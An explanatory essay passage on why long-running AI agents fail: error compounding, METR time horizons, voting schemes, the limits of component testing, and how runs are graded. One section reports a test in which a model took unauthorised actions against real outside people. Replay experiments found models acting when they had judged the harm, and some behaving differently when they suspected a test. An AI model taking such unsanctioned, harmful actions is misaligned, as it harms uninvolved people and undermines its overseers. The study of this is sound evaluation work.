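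Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes did not automatically count against later turns. That left two possible causes for the decline, the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it. To separate the two causes, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

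Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The effect also appeared in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

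The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Another possible explanation is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. In models that did not reason, deleting old turns from the context also reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

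Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models all date from 2025, and adding numbers is far from a typical agent task. However, the researchers also report self-conditioning on GAIA and on simulated shopping and household tasks.

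Even with reasoning, a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a chain of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

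In a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, most of the harm came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the harm. The second half of a long chain was also much less reliable than the first. In the first Qwen3-8B experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was 49.5 points lower than if the model had done steps 25 to 48 as reliably as steps 1 to 24. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, with the correct starting value, the error rate fell to that of a short task.

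### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps, since one agent may fix a bug in three calls and another in thirty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that an agent completes with 50% probability. It does not measure the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

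METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

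P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives one half. Success is 80% where (t / h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and an eighth if β is 2/3.

The slope is gentle because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches 80% overall only on much shorter tasks, because few of those are tasks it never solves.

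Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays figures from a report METR published in May 2026. The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR judged that the companies' best internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. Using its enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days.

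Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why she does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The test contains few very long tasks, their human times are more often guesses, and the model solves nearly every task in the test, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

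The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time and found that difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

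A horizon on METR's tasks is also a poor guide to how long an agent can work unaided in an office. METR notes that its tasks are well specified and automatically scored, and that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures for internal work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the estimates from other benchmark scores instead of METR's own measurements, but METR's caveats give reason to expect a large gap.

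### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline in METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying in each second. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, then

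P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. This is the pⁿ formula with human minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of all four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Later data do not fit a single half-life per agent. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the reported figure is an hour and a half. Across the models Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is roughly four to ten times the 80% horizon, while the half-life model predicts three times. According to Zhao, a 2026 analysis by Hamilton fitted curves that allow the hazard rate to change with task length, and found that it falls for leading models and even faster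 for people. Ord accepted this and wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

Zhao shows that the average hazard can fall with task length even if agents do not become safer as they get further into a task. As in the example of easy and hard tasks above, this happens when every task has its own constant hazard, because agents fail the hard ones early. A curve in which the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less can always arise in this way, so it does not establish that agents become safer within a task, as they might if the difficult decisions came early. Such a curve is even compatible with a hazard that rises within every task.

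If the hazard is constant, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task, since both involve four hours of risk. If tasks of every length also have the same mixture of low and high hazards, the length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which that length was only about 2.4 times shorter. A hazard that rises during each task would explain this, or long tasks that are harder from the first minute.

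METR's data can't distinguish these two explanations, because METR records only whether a run succeeded in the end. The chained calculations show that the second can occur, since their early steps became harder when the task was longer. Zhao's evidence for a rising hazard is also weaker in some subsets of the data. In METR's newer task set, the evidence was clear for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The single half-life fails as a forecast of high reliability, but how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task remains unknown.

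### A million steps without an error

At 99% step accuracy, the formula gives a million-step task no realistic chance of success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) nevertheless completed one without a mistake. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

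Their system, MAKER, makes every move a separate subtask. The model receives the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, without the long history of earlier moves. The system samples several answers and accepts the first one that is k votes ahead of every other. If all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, and the votes are independent, the correct answer wins with probability

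pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million steps, so a million-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. With k = 4, the failure rate per step drops by a factor of 99 and the task succeeds 99% of the time, using roughly four calls per step. Each additional vote of margin allows a task about 99 times as long at the same success rate, so the necessary k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Meyerson and colleagues show. Even a model that errs on nearly one step in ten could finish a million steps with a practical value of k.

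The pⁿ formula still applies here, but p is now the accuracy of a whole vote, which can be far higher than that of a single call. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise attributes reliability to splitting work into tiny subtasks and checking each one. Voting on large pieces of work seems to help much less. Sinha and colleagues found that, in their addition task, a majority vote over complete answers only slightly increased the length a model could handle.

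The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A known rule determines every move, so the model doesn't have to discover the plan as it goes. The model needs only the current position of the 20 disks, so its context stays short and free of earlier mistakes. Each position has one correct next move, so a program can count matching votes. A losing vote does no damage because the system makes a move only after the count.

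The model must also be right more often than wrong at every step. If it picks the correct move only 40% of the time at some step and its wrong answers agree, a vote with k = 4 lowers its accuracy there to 16%, and one such step makes a million-step task likely to fail.

Dana's request has some of these features. An agent could vote on which order to open, since the order numbers either match or differ and reading a record changes nothing. Voting on the message in call 3 would be harder, because ten good replies may all be worded differently. The long tasks in METR's tests are even less like the puzzle. METR chooses work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

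## When tests of the parts predict the whole agent

To estimate how often the shop's agent handles refunds correctly, a tester could test each of its five steps separately and combine the results. This would require fewer resources than running whole conversations, and it would work very well for the Towers of Hanoi. It works less well for most agents because the tester chooses the inputs for a component test, while in a run they come from earlier calls and the environment.

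### Chosen inputs and inherited inputs

In call 3 of Dana's request, the agent either offers a refund or declines one. Let a(c) be the probability that this call leads towards the right outcome when its context is c. Then

component score = Σ test(c) × a(c)

quality in runs = Σ run(c) × a(c)

where test(c) is the share of the tester's contexts that are c, and run(c) is the share of actual runs that reach call 3 with that context. The two results are sure to agree only if the shares are the same, or if the agent handles every context equally well.

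Suppose call 3 succeeds 95% of the time when this month's order is open. It still succeeds 20% of the time when last year's order is open, because the agent sometimes notices the date and goes back. A tester who writes only contexts with the right order open will measure 95%. But if call 2 opens the right order in 80% of runs, call 3 succeeds in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80%, of runs. Raising call 2's success rate to 95% would raise call 3's to 91% without any change to call 3.

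A deterministic agent would have the same problem. An agent running on batch-invariant kernels at temperature 0, in a frozen environment, could still open last year's order for Dana every time. The component test with the right order would always pass, and Dana would never get her money. Each a(c) would be either 0 or 1, and each task would lead to only one context per call, but the tester would still have to run calls 1 and 2 to find out which context that is. In ordinary software, too, two deterministic functions can each pass their own tests and fail together because one returns dollars and the other expects cents. Non-determinism increases the number of contexts a single task can lead to, which makes the problem harder to deal with but doesn't cause it.

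### Impossible, impractical, or in need of data

The claim that component tests can't predict an agent's behaviour may mean that prediction is impossible in principle, that it is impractical, or that it requires data from whole runs.

In a closed test environment, prediction is possible in principle. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's responses, each given its context, and the environment's responses, each given what came before:

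P(trajectory) = P(G₁ | C₁) × P(R₁ | C₁, G₁) × P(G₂ | C₂) × P(R₂ | C₂, G₂) × …

An agent's success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in the correct outcome. Every factor in those probabilities describes one call or one response, so complete knowledge of the parts would be enough to work out the behaviour of the whole. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that the behaviour of agents "cannot be exhaustively predicted from their design" and that researchers have to observe it, much as biologists observe animals. Their argument is a good reason to watch agents at work, but it rests on how open-ended the agents' tasks and surroundings are and doesn't establish that prediction is impossible.

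In practice, there are too many contexts to test. If each step can turn out in ten materially different ways, call 5 has 10,000 possible contexts and call 31 has 10³⁰. Nearly all of these are very unlikely, so a tester could test just the common ones, but the obvious way to learn which ones are common is to run the agent. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, add that developers often don't disclose how a commercial system works inside and that its components may not be easy to separate. They propose a large set of tests for separate mental abilities, but still call end-to-end evaluation of important workflows "absolutely critical" before deployment.

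Data from whole runs makes the task much easier. The tester records the contexts in which call 3 actually took place and tests the call on a sample of them, so that test(c) matches run(c). Component tests are then informative, but only about the agent that produced the recordings. If call 2 changes, call 3 may receive different contexts, so the tester needs fresh runs at least as far as call 3.

### A better retriever and a worse system

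Suppose the shop also has an assistant that answers questions about products from several thousand pages of manuals. A retriever, which is a search program, selects passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The retriever finds the right passage for 80% of questions. The model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has that passage and never without it, so the system succeeds on

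0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

of questions. The shop then installs a new retriever that finds the right passage for 90% of questions, partly because it returns twenty passages each time instead of five. In this longer text, the model more often picks up a detail about a different kettle, and its accuracy falls to 75%. The system now succeeds on

0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%

The retriever's score on its own test rises ten points to 90%. The answering step still scores 90% on its old test, which supplies five passages per question. Multiplying the two scores gives a forecast of 81%, yet customers get worse answers than before. The new retriever would improve on the previous 72% only if the answering step stayed above 80%, since 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

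A component test can catch this if the tester feeds the answering step the new retriever's output. The test then shows 75%, and multiplication gives the right result again. Such a test is easy to write when there is one handover between two steps. But an agent that searches, reads, and decides what to search for next has many handovers, and a long search result in call 2 usually stays in the context of every later call.

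### Conditions for a reliable forecast

Tests of the parts predict the whole when four conditions hold:

- The test inputs match the inputs that arise in runs, in content, in length and in how often each kind occurs.
- Errors do not interact, so a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely.
- The tester knows the rule that combines the results of the parts into the result of the system.
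- The interfaces are stable, so a new version of one part hands the others the same sort of input as the old version did.

The new retriever broke the last of these, but interacting errors can make a forecast wrong even when every interface stays the same. Suppose the answering step gets 90% of questions right when the tester always gives it the right passage, and the retriever again finds 80% of the passages. If the two fail independently, the system succeeds on 72% of questions. If the answering step fails only on questions where the retriever also fails, the system succeeds on 80%, and if the two never fail on the same question, it succeeds on 70%. Some overlap is likely in practice, because a badly worded question is hard for both. The possible range is much wider with many steps. Thirty-one steps that each succeed on 99% of tasks could together succeed on anywhere from 69% to 99%.

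The rule for combining component scores is easy to get wrong too. Multiplying them is right if every part has to work. But if the model can search again after a poor result, or already knows the answer from its training, the product will underestimate how well the system does, even if every component score is exact.

Component tests can put an upper limit on the whole system's success rate with fewer assumptions than they need to predict the rate itself. If the assistant can't answer without the right passage, and the retriever finds that passage 80% of the time, the whole system can succeed at most 80% of the time, however good the answering step is. Component tests can therefore rule out some inadequate systems without end-to-end testing. They also help explain why a run failed.

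Some parts of an agent meet the conditions well. The shop's refund tool is ordinary code that takes a fixed list of arguments, so if it rejects unknown cards in a test, it will reject them in a run. The million-step puzzle met the conditions almost perfectly because each call received only the current position and a known rule. The difficult parts are those that depend on a growing context. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume component results carry over to the assembled system. Agents weaken this assumption because outputs that are valid on their own may conflict when the system combines them. They conclude that the documented methods can support narrow claims about such a system, such as how it behaves within a bounded mission,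 but not broad ones.

### Systems with a fixed order of calls

Much of the research on composition concerns compound systems, which combine several model calls in an order the designer chose in advance. These systems are simpler than agents, so if tests of their parts didn't predict how the whole system performs, such tests would be unlikely to work for agents.

An early study, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), examined systems that send the same question to a model many times and take a majority vote. Accuracy often rose with the number of calls at first and then fell, which the study attributed to the mix of easy and hard questions in the test sets. For example, suppose 60% of the questions are easy, and a model has an 85% chance of answering each of them correctly and a 40% chance on each of the others. If calls are independent and wrong answers to the same question always agree,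 expected accuracy rises from 67% with one call to about 71% with five, then falls toward 60% as more calls make the vote almost always right on easy questions and almost always wrong on hard ones.

| Votes per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Another model might have a 67% chance of answering each question correctly. With one call it would get the same average score as the first model, but with enough votes its score would approach 100%. The average score of a single call is therefore not enough to predict the result of the vote. A tester who measured the accuracy on each question could predict it exactly, since the calls are independent and the rule for combining them is known. The models in the study are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

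*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence about testing the parts. It presents LLMSelector, a method for choosing which model each module of a system should call. With three modules and ten candidate models, there are 1,000 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. LLMSelector starts with a random choice and then improves one module at a time. It tries every candidate in that module, uses a language model to estimate how well the module does on each training question, and keeps the candidate that does best on the most questions. It stops when a full pass over the modules changes nothing. In this example, one pass takes 30 comparisons instead of 1,000.

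This works only if improving one module while the others stay the same usually improves the whole system, and the paper reports that it often does. Its systems included debates between several copies of a model and repeated self-correction. Accuracy was between 5% and 70% higher than when every module used the same model.

LLMSelector is not strictly a component test, though, because it scores a module inside the current system, where the inputs come from the other modules rather than from a tester. This design meets the condition about matching inputs, which may be a large part of why the method works. The word "usually" also allows for exceptions, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a possible one from a web research benchmark in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A team of strong Claude models scored 32% with a strong Claude model as its coordinator and 42% with a weaker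 one. But the same swap made teams of OpenAI and Google models worse, and the ten-point gain might be luck, since each team was tested on at most 100 questions.

### The same step alone and in a run

A direct test of the argument would measure the same step twice, once with inputs supplied by a tester and once with inputs from an actual run. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this, using 200 research questions drawn from academic papers in ten fields. Answering each question requires planning, searching for sources and writing a report. In the end-to-end mode, an agent does all three. In the isolated mode, a model receives an expert-written plan and the correct sources, and only writes the report. In both modes, the researchers scored the report against 15 to 20 true-or-false claims about the paper the question came from.

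| Developer | Accuracy of reports, isolated | Accuracy of reports, end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 78.1% | 59.9% |
| Perplexity | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| OpenAI | 72.4% | 59.2% |
| xAI | 68.7% | 31.4% |

The isolated scores ranked the developers in nearly the same order as the end-to-end scores, with only Perplexity and OpenAI changing places. But they predicted the gaps between developers poorly. xAI was about 9 points behind Google in the isolated mode and more than 28 points behind end to end. Some of this difference may not be due to composition, because the two modes tested slightly different systems. The isolated scores are for general models such as o3, and the end-to-end scores are for commercial research products such as OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which have their own training, instructions and tools.

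The results for review papers also show how a supposed upper limit can fail. The agents had to find the works that each review cites. All of them scored below 4% for search accuracy, and OpenAI's product found only about 5% of the cited works. Its reports still reached 57.0% accuracy on review papers, slightly below the 59.7% that o3 reached when given all the right sources, so other sources or the model's own knowledge must have been almost as useful as the cited works. For Google, the difference on the same papers was 29 points, so the effect of a failed search varied greatly between systems.

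Models that solve a task well from one complete instruction can do much worse when the same information arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split such instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models received all the pieces at once, as a list, they did nearly as well as with the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance fell because the models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then held on to it when more information came in.

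In that experiment, the models' best conversations became only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad conversations roughly doubled. A tester who ran each task once with a complete instruction would have missed the lower average and the greater spread. The experiment used 2025 models in conversations without tools, and newer models may do better. However, agents commonly receive their instructions over several messages. Dana, for example, may not mention until her third message that she also wants to return the mugs.

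### Choosing an arrangement of agents

Developers also combine several agents into one system, where each part is itself an agent. Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements on six benchmarks, with up to nine models and 260 configurations in total. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and matched their computing budgets. One arrangement was a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked independently, worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with debate.

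Combining the same agents into a team could greatly improve results or greatly worsen them. On a financial analysis benchmark, a single agent succeeded on 34.9% of tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63.1%. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded on 56.8%, a team with a coordinator on 28.2% and a team of independent agents on 17.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news about it. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a team uses its budget on messages about those steps.

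They then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the properties of the language model, the task and the arrangement. On held-out configurations, it explained about 37% of the variation in scores. A simpler version, using only a general capability index for the language model and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little to the score predictions. The full model was far better at ranking the arrangements, picking the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version that used only the language model's capability and 20% for a random guess.

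*ADRA-Bank* showed the same pattern of fairly good rankings and poor forecasts of the actual scores. The 87% is not a success for component tests, because the inputs to the prediction included the single agent's score on the benchmark, which is an end-to-end result, and measurements of how the teams behaved in complete runs. The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and success rates on an entirely new benchmark remained hard to predict. On two of the benchmarks, each score is based on only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the arrangement that scored best there may sometimes have done so by luck.

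The capability index on its own is closer to a component test, because it combines results from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Its correlation with the models' average score as single agents was 0.45, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The sample of nine models is small, and a wider range, including some very weak ones, would probably give a higher correlation.

The paper reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator, relative to a single agent. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, so 17.2 is not a forecast of how often a team will fail. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a factor of about 1.2. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own once the other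 measurements were included. A coordinator that checks the others' work does seem to limit the spread of errors.

### Judging an action and taking it

One component test for safety is to ask a model whether an action would be acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that the answer can be a poor predictor of what the model does in the middle of a task.

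The research followed a July 2026 cybersecurity test with internet access, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against people and organisations that had no part in the exercise. It did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the most serious case caused no real-world harm. In that run, the model described the people affected as simulated characters.

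Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before a harmful step in the most serious run. The researchers started from a summary of the run so far, of the kind that many scaffolds substitute for old messages. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person affected was real and unconnected with the exercise. From each edited summary, they did one of two things:

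- They let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no connection to the internet.
- They asked the model directly about the person and about what the exercise allowed.

Given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the action would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 pieces, it went ahead in every resumed run the researchers observed. When they added a section to the summary expressly ruling out the action, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

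Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently went ahead in circumstances where they said, when asked, that real people would come to harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never went ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its good result is uncertain evidence about ordinary use.

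The questions met the condition about matching inputs unusually well, since the model had the same summary in both cases. Only the final request differed, and that was enough to change how the model responded. Asking about harm directs a model to consider it, while the task directs the model to make progress. Models had reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the resumed runs where they went ahead, depending on the model. In many of those runs, then, the model may have gone ahead without judging the harm, rather than ignoring its own judgement. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over to direct questions better than to long and difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

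One weakness of simulated replays is that a model that suspects a simulation may act more freely than it would in reality. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it voiced that suspicion too often. But suspicion alone doesn't explain why a model would answer, from the same summary, that the people were real. The experiment also suggests a better component test than asking the model a question. A tester can restore the context from a point in a recorded run, let the model continue, and see what it does.

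### Safe agents in an unsafe group

The argument about composition also applies to safety between agents. The shop might have a refund agent and a warehouse agent. The refund agent refunds an expensive item only if the warehouse has recorded its return. The warehouse agent records a return when it finds the parcel or, because parcels sometimes go missing, when the refund agent confirms that the customer is owed a refund. Both agents behave sensibly when tested with truthful messages from the other. When they run together, each can rely on the other's confirmation, and the shop can refund a coffee machine even though neither agent has evidence that it was returned.

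Limits on single agents can fail in a similar way. If ten agents may each refund a customer up to $100 a day without approval, a customer who contacts all ten can collect $1,000 in a day even though no agent exceeds its limit.

False information can also spread through a group whose members each resist it fairly well. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a group and measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. Where the agents worked in a chain, the statement moved along it step by step. The paper's mathematical model takes into account that an agent may hear the same error from several others. In a simple version, each of m neighbours persuades the agent independently with probability q, and the agent adopts the error with probability

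1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With q = 0.2, an agent accepts the error 20% of the time if it hears it once and 67% of the time if it hears it from five neighbours. A component test with a single misleading message would measure only the first case, so it would make the agent look more robust than it is in a well-connected group.

Groups of agents can also be safer than their members. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams without such checks made 4.6% more. A tester who rejected every agent that sometimes errs would rule out some good teams.

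The shop can test its own refund and warehouse agents together because it controls both. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that companies' agents increasingly deal with agents from other organisations, and that failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can address. Companies that share a platform with agreed rules could at least arrange joint tests. On the open internet, the shop doesn't know in advance which agents its own will meet, so it can only test against substitutes it has written or chosen. Real customers' agents may send something quite different.

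## Grading a long run and locating its failures

Tests of an agent's parts often don't predict how the whole agent will perform, so a tester usually has to run the complete agent and then judge what it did. Dana's refund takes only five calls, but in *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected failed runs averaging 66 steps from a simulated online retailer. The tester has to find out whether a run that long succeeded and, if it failed, which steps to fix.

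### From the final database to the conversation

Grading usually starts with the outcome and then moves to the trajectory. For Dana's refund it could go like this:

1. Capture the outcome. When the run ends, the grader saves a copy of the shop's database and of every message the agent sent.
2. Check the required state. The database must contain the correct $40 refund to Dana's card.
3. Check for forbidden side effects. The grader compares the database with a copy from before the run. Apart from the refund and routine log entries, nothing may differ, so a second refund for the mugs or a changed delivery address fails the run.
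4. Examine the trajectory. Dana must have agreed to the amount before the refund, and what the agent told her must be true.

For their database checks, Canale and Soulis wrote a program that compares refunds to the cent, along with cancellations, stock movements and required emails. They tested the program on 720 generated tasks. On every task, it passed a script that made exactly the expected changes and failed an agent that did nothing. Testing with a do-nothing agent takes little effort, and it would expose the fault in τ-bench that lets empty responses count as successes.

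The database's final state doesn't show the order of events, which is one reason to look at the trajectory as well. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioners' guide, recommends separately checking a tool call's name, arguments, result and the state it leaves behind. When an agent cancels an order, for example, the order's status should change before the agent tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded.

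### Code, models and people as graders

| Grader | Suitable checks for Dana's refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Amount, card, order number, no other changes | Rejects valid results that the programmer did not foresee |
| Language model | Whether Dana agreed, whether the agent described the rules correctly | Can be wrong, and can grade the same run differently twice |
| Person | Whether an annoyed customer would accept the tone, whether the other graders are right | Slow and expensive |

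Dana might agree to the refund by writing "Yes, please", "go ahead" or "fine, but I'm not happy about it". A program that searches for the word "yes" would miss two. A language model would probably recognise all three, but it might also mistake "And the mugs?" for agreement. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever that is enough, using models where the task needs more flexibility, and using people mainly to check the models' grades. It also advises testers to let a model answer "Unknown" and to grade each criterion in a separate call.

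Some model graders are fairly accurate. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave GPT-5 each τ-bench conversation in full, along with the shop's or airline's rules and the expected solution, and had it look for violations. They checked 150 of its reported violations by hand and confirmed that 89% were real. This figure doesn't account for any violations GPT-5 may have missed.

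*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a much worse result for a smaller model, Mistral-24B. When asked whether each of 660 τ-bench runs had succeeded, the model called 99% of them failures. Because 596 of the runs had failed, about 90% of its verdicts were right, but they were useless for finding the 64 successes. The probabilities it attached to its verdicts also separated successes from failures no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human colleague as a failed one, so the conversation alone is weak evidence of the outcome.

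### Different routes to the same refund

Suppose the grader required the agent to make exactly the same five calls as the successful run, in the same order. An agent that opened last year's order, noticed the date and then opened the right one would fail, even though Dana would get her $40. Anthropic found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

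Coding benchmarks can have this problem even though they grade only the result. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues point out in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) that SWE-bench takes its tests from the project developers' original change. The tests may expect particular functions with particular arguments, so they can reject code that fixes the bug in another way.

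The expected outcome can also be too narrow. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might disagree and want the loophole closed. Either way, the failing grade misrepresents the model's ability, and a tester would notice this only by reading the run.

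A grader can avoid many of these errors by checking only the constraints that every valid run must satisfy. In Dana's case, the refund must come after her agreement and the confirmation must come after the refund, but the agent may look up the orders in any way. Gorinova and colleagues propose similar constraints for code, such as a rule that new code should follow the project's conventions. They think the central open problem in evaluating coding agents is how to write down what a system should do without prescribing how it does it.

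### Successful runs that broke the rules

A grader that checks only the final database will pass an agent that refunds Dana without asking her. It will also pass an agent that never checked the delivery date, if the order happened to be recent. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, to find out how common such successes are. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

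| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: successes without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: successes without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

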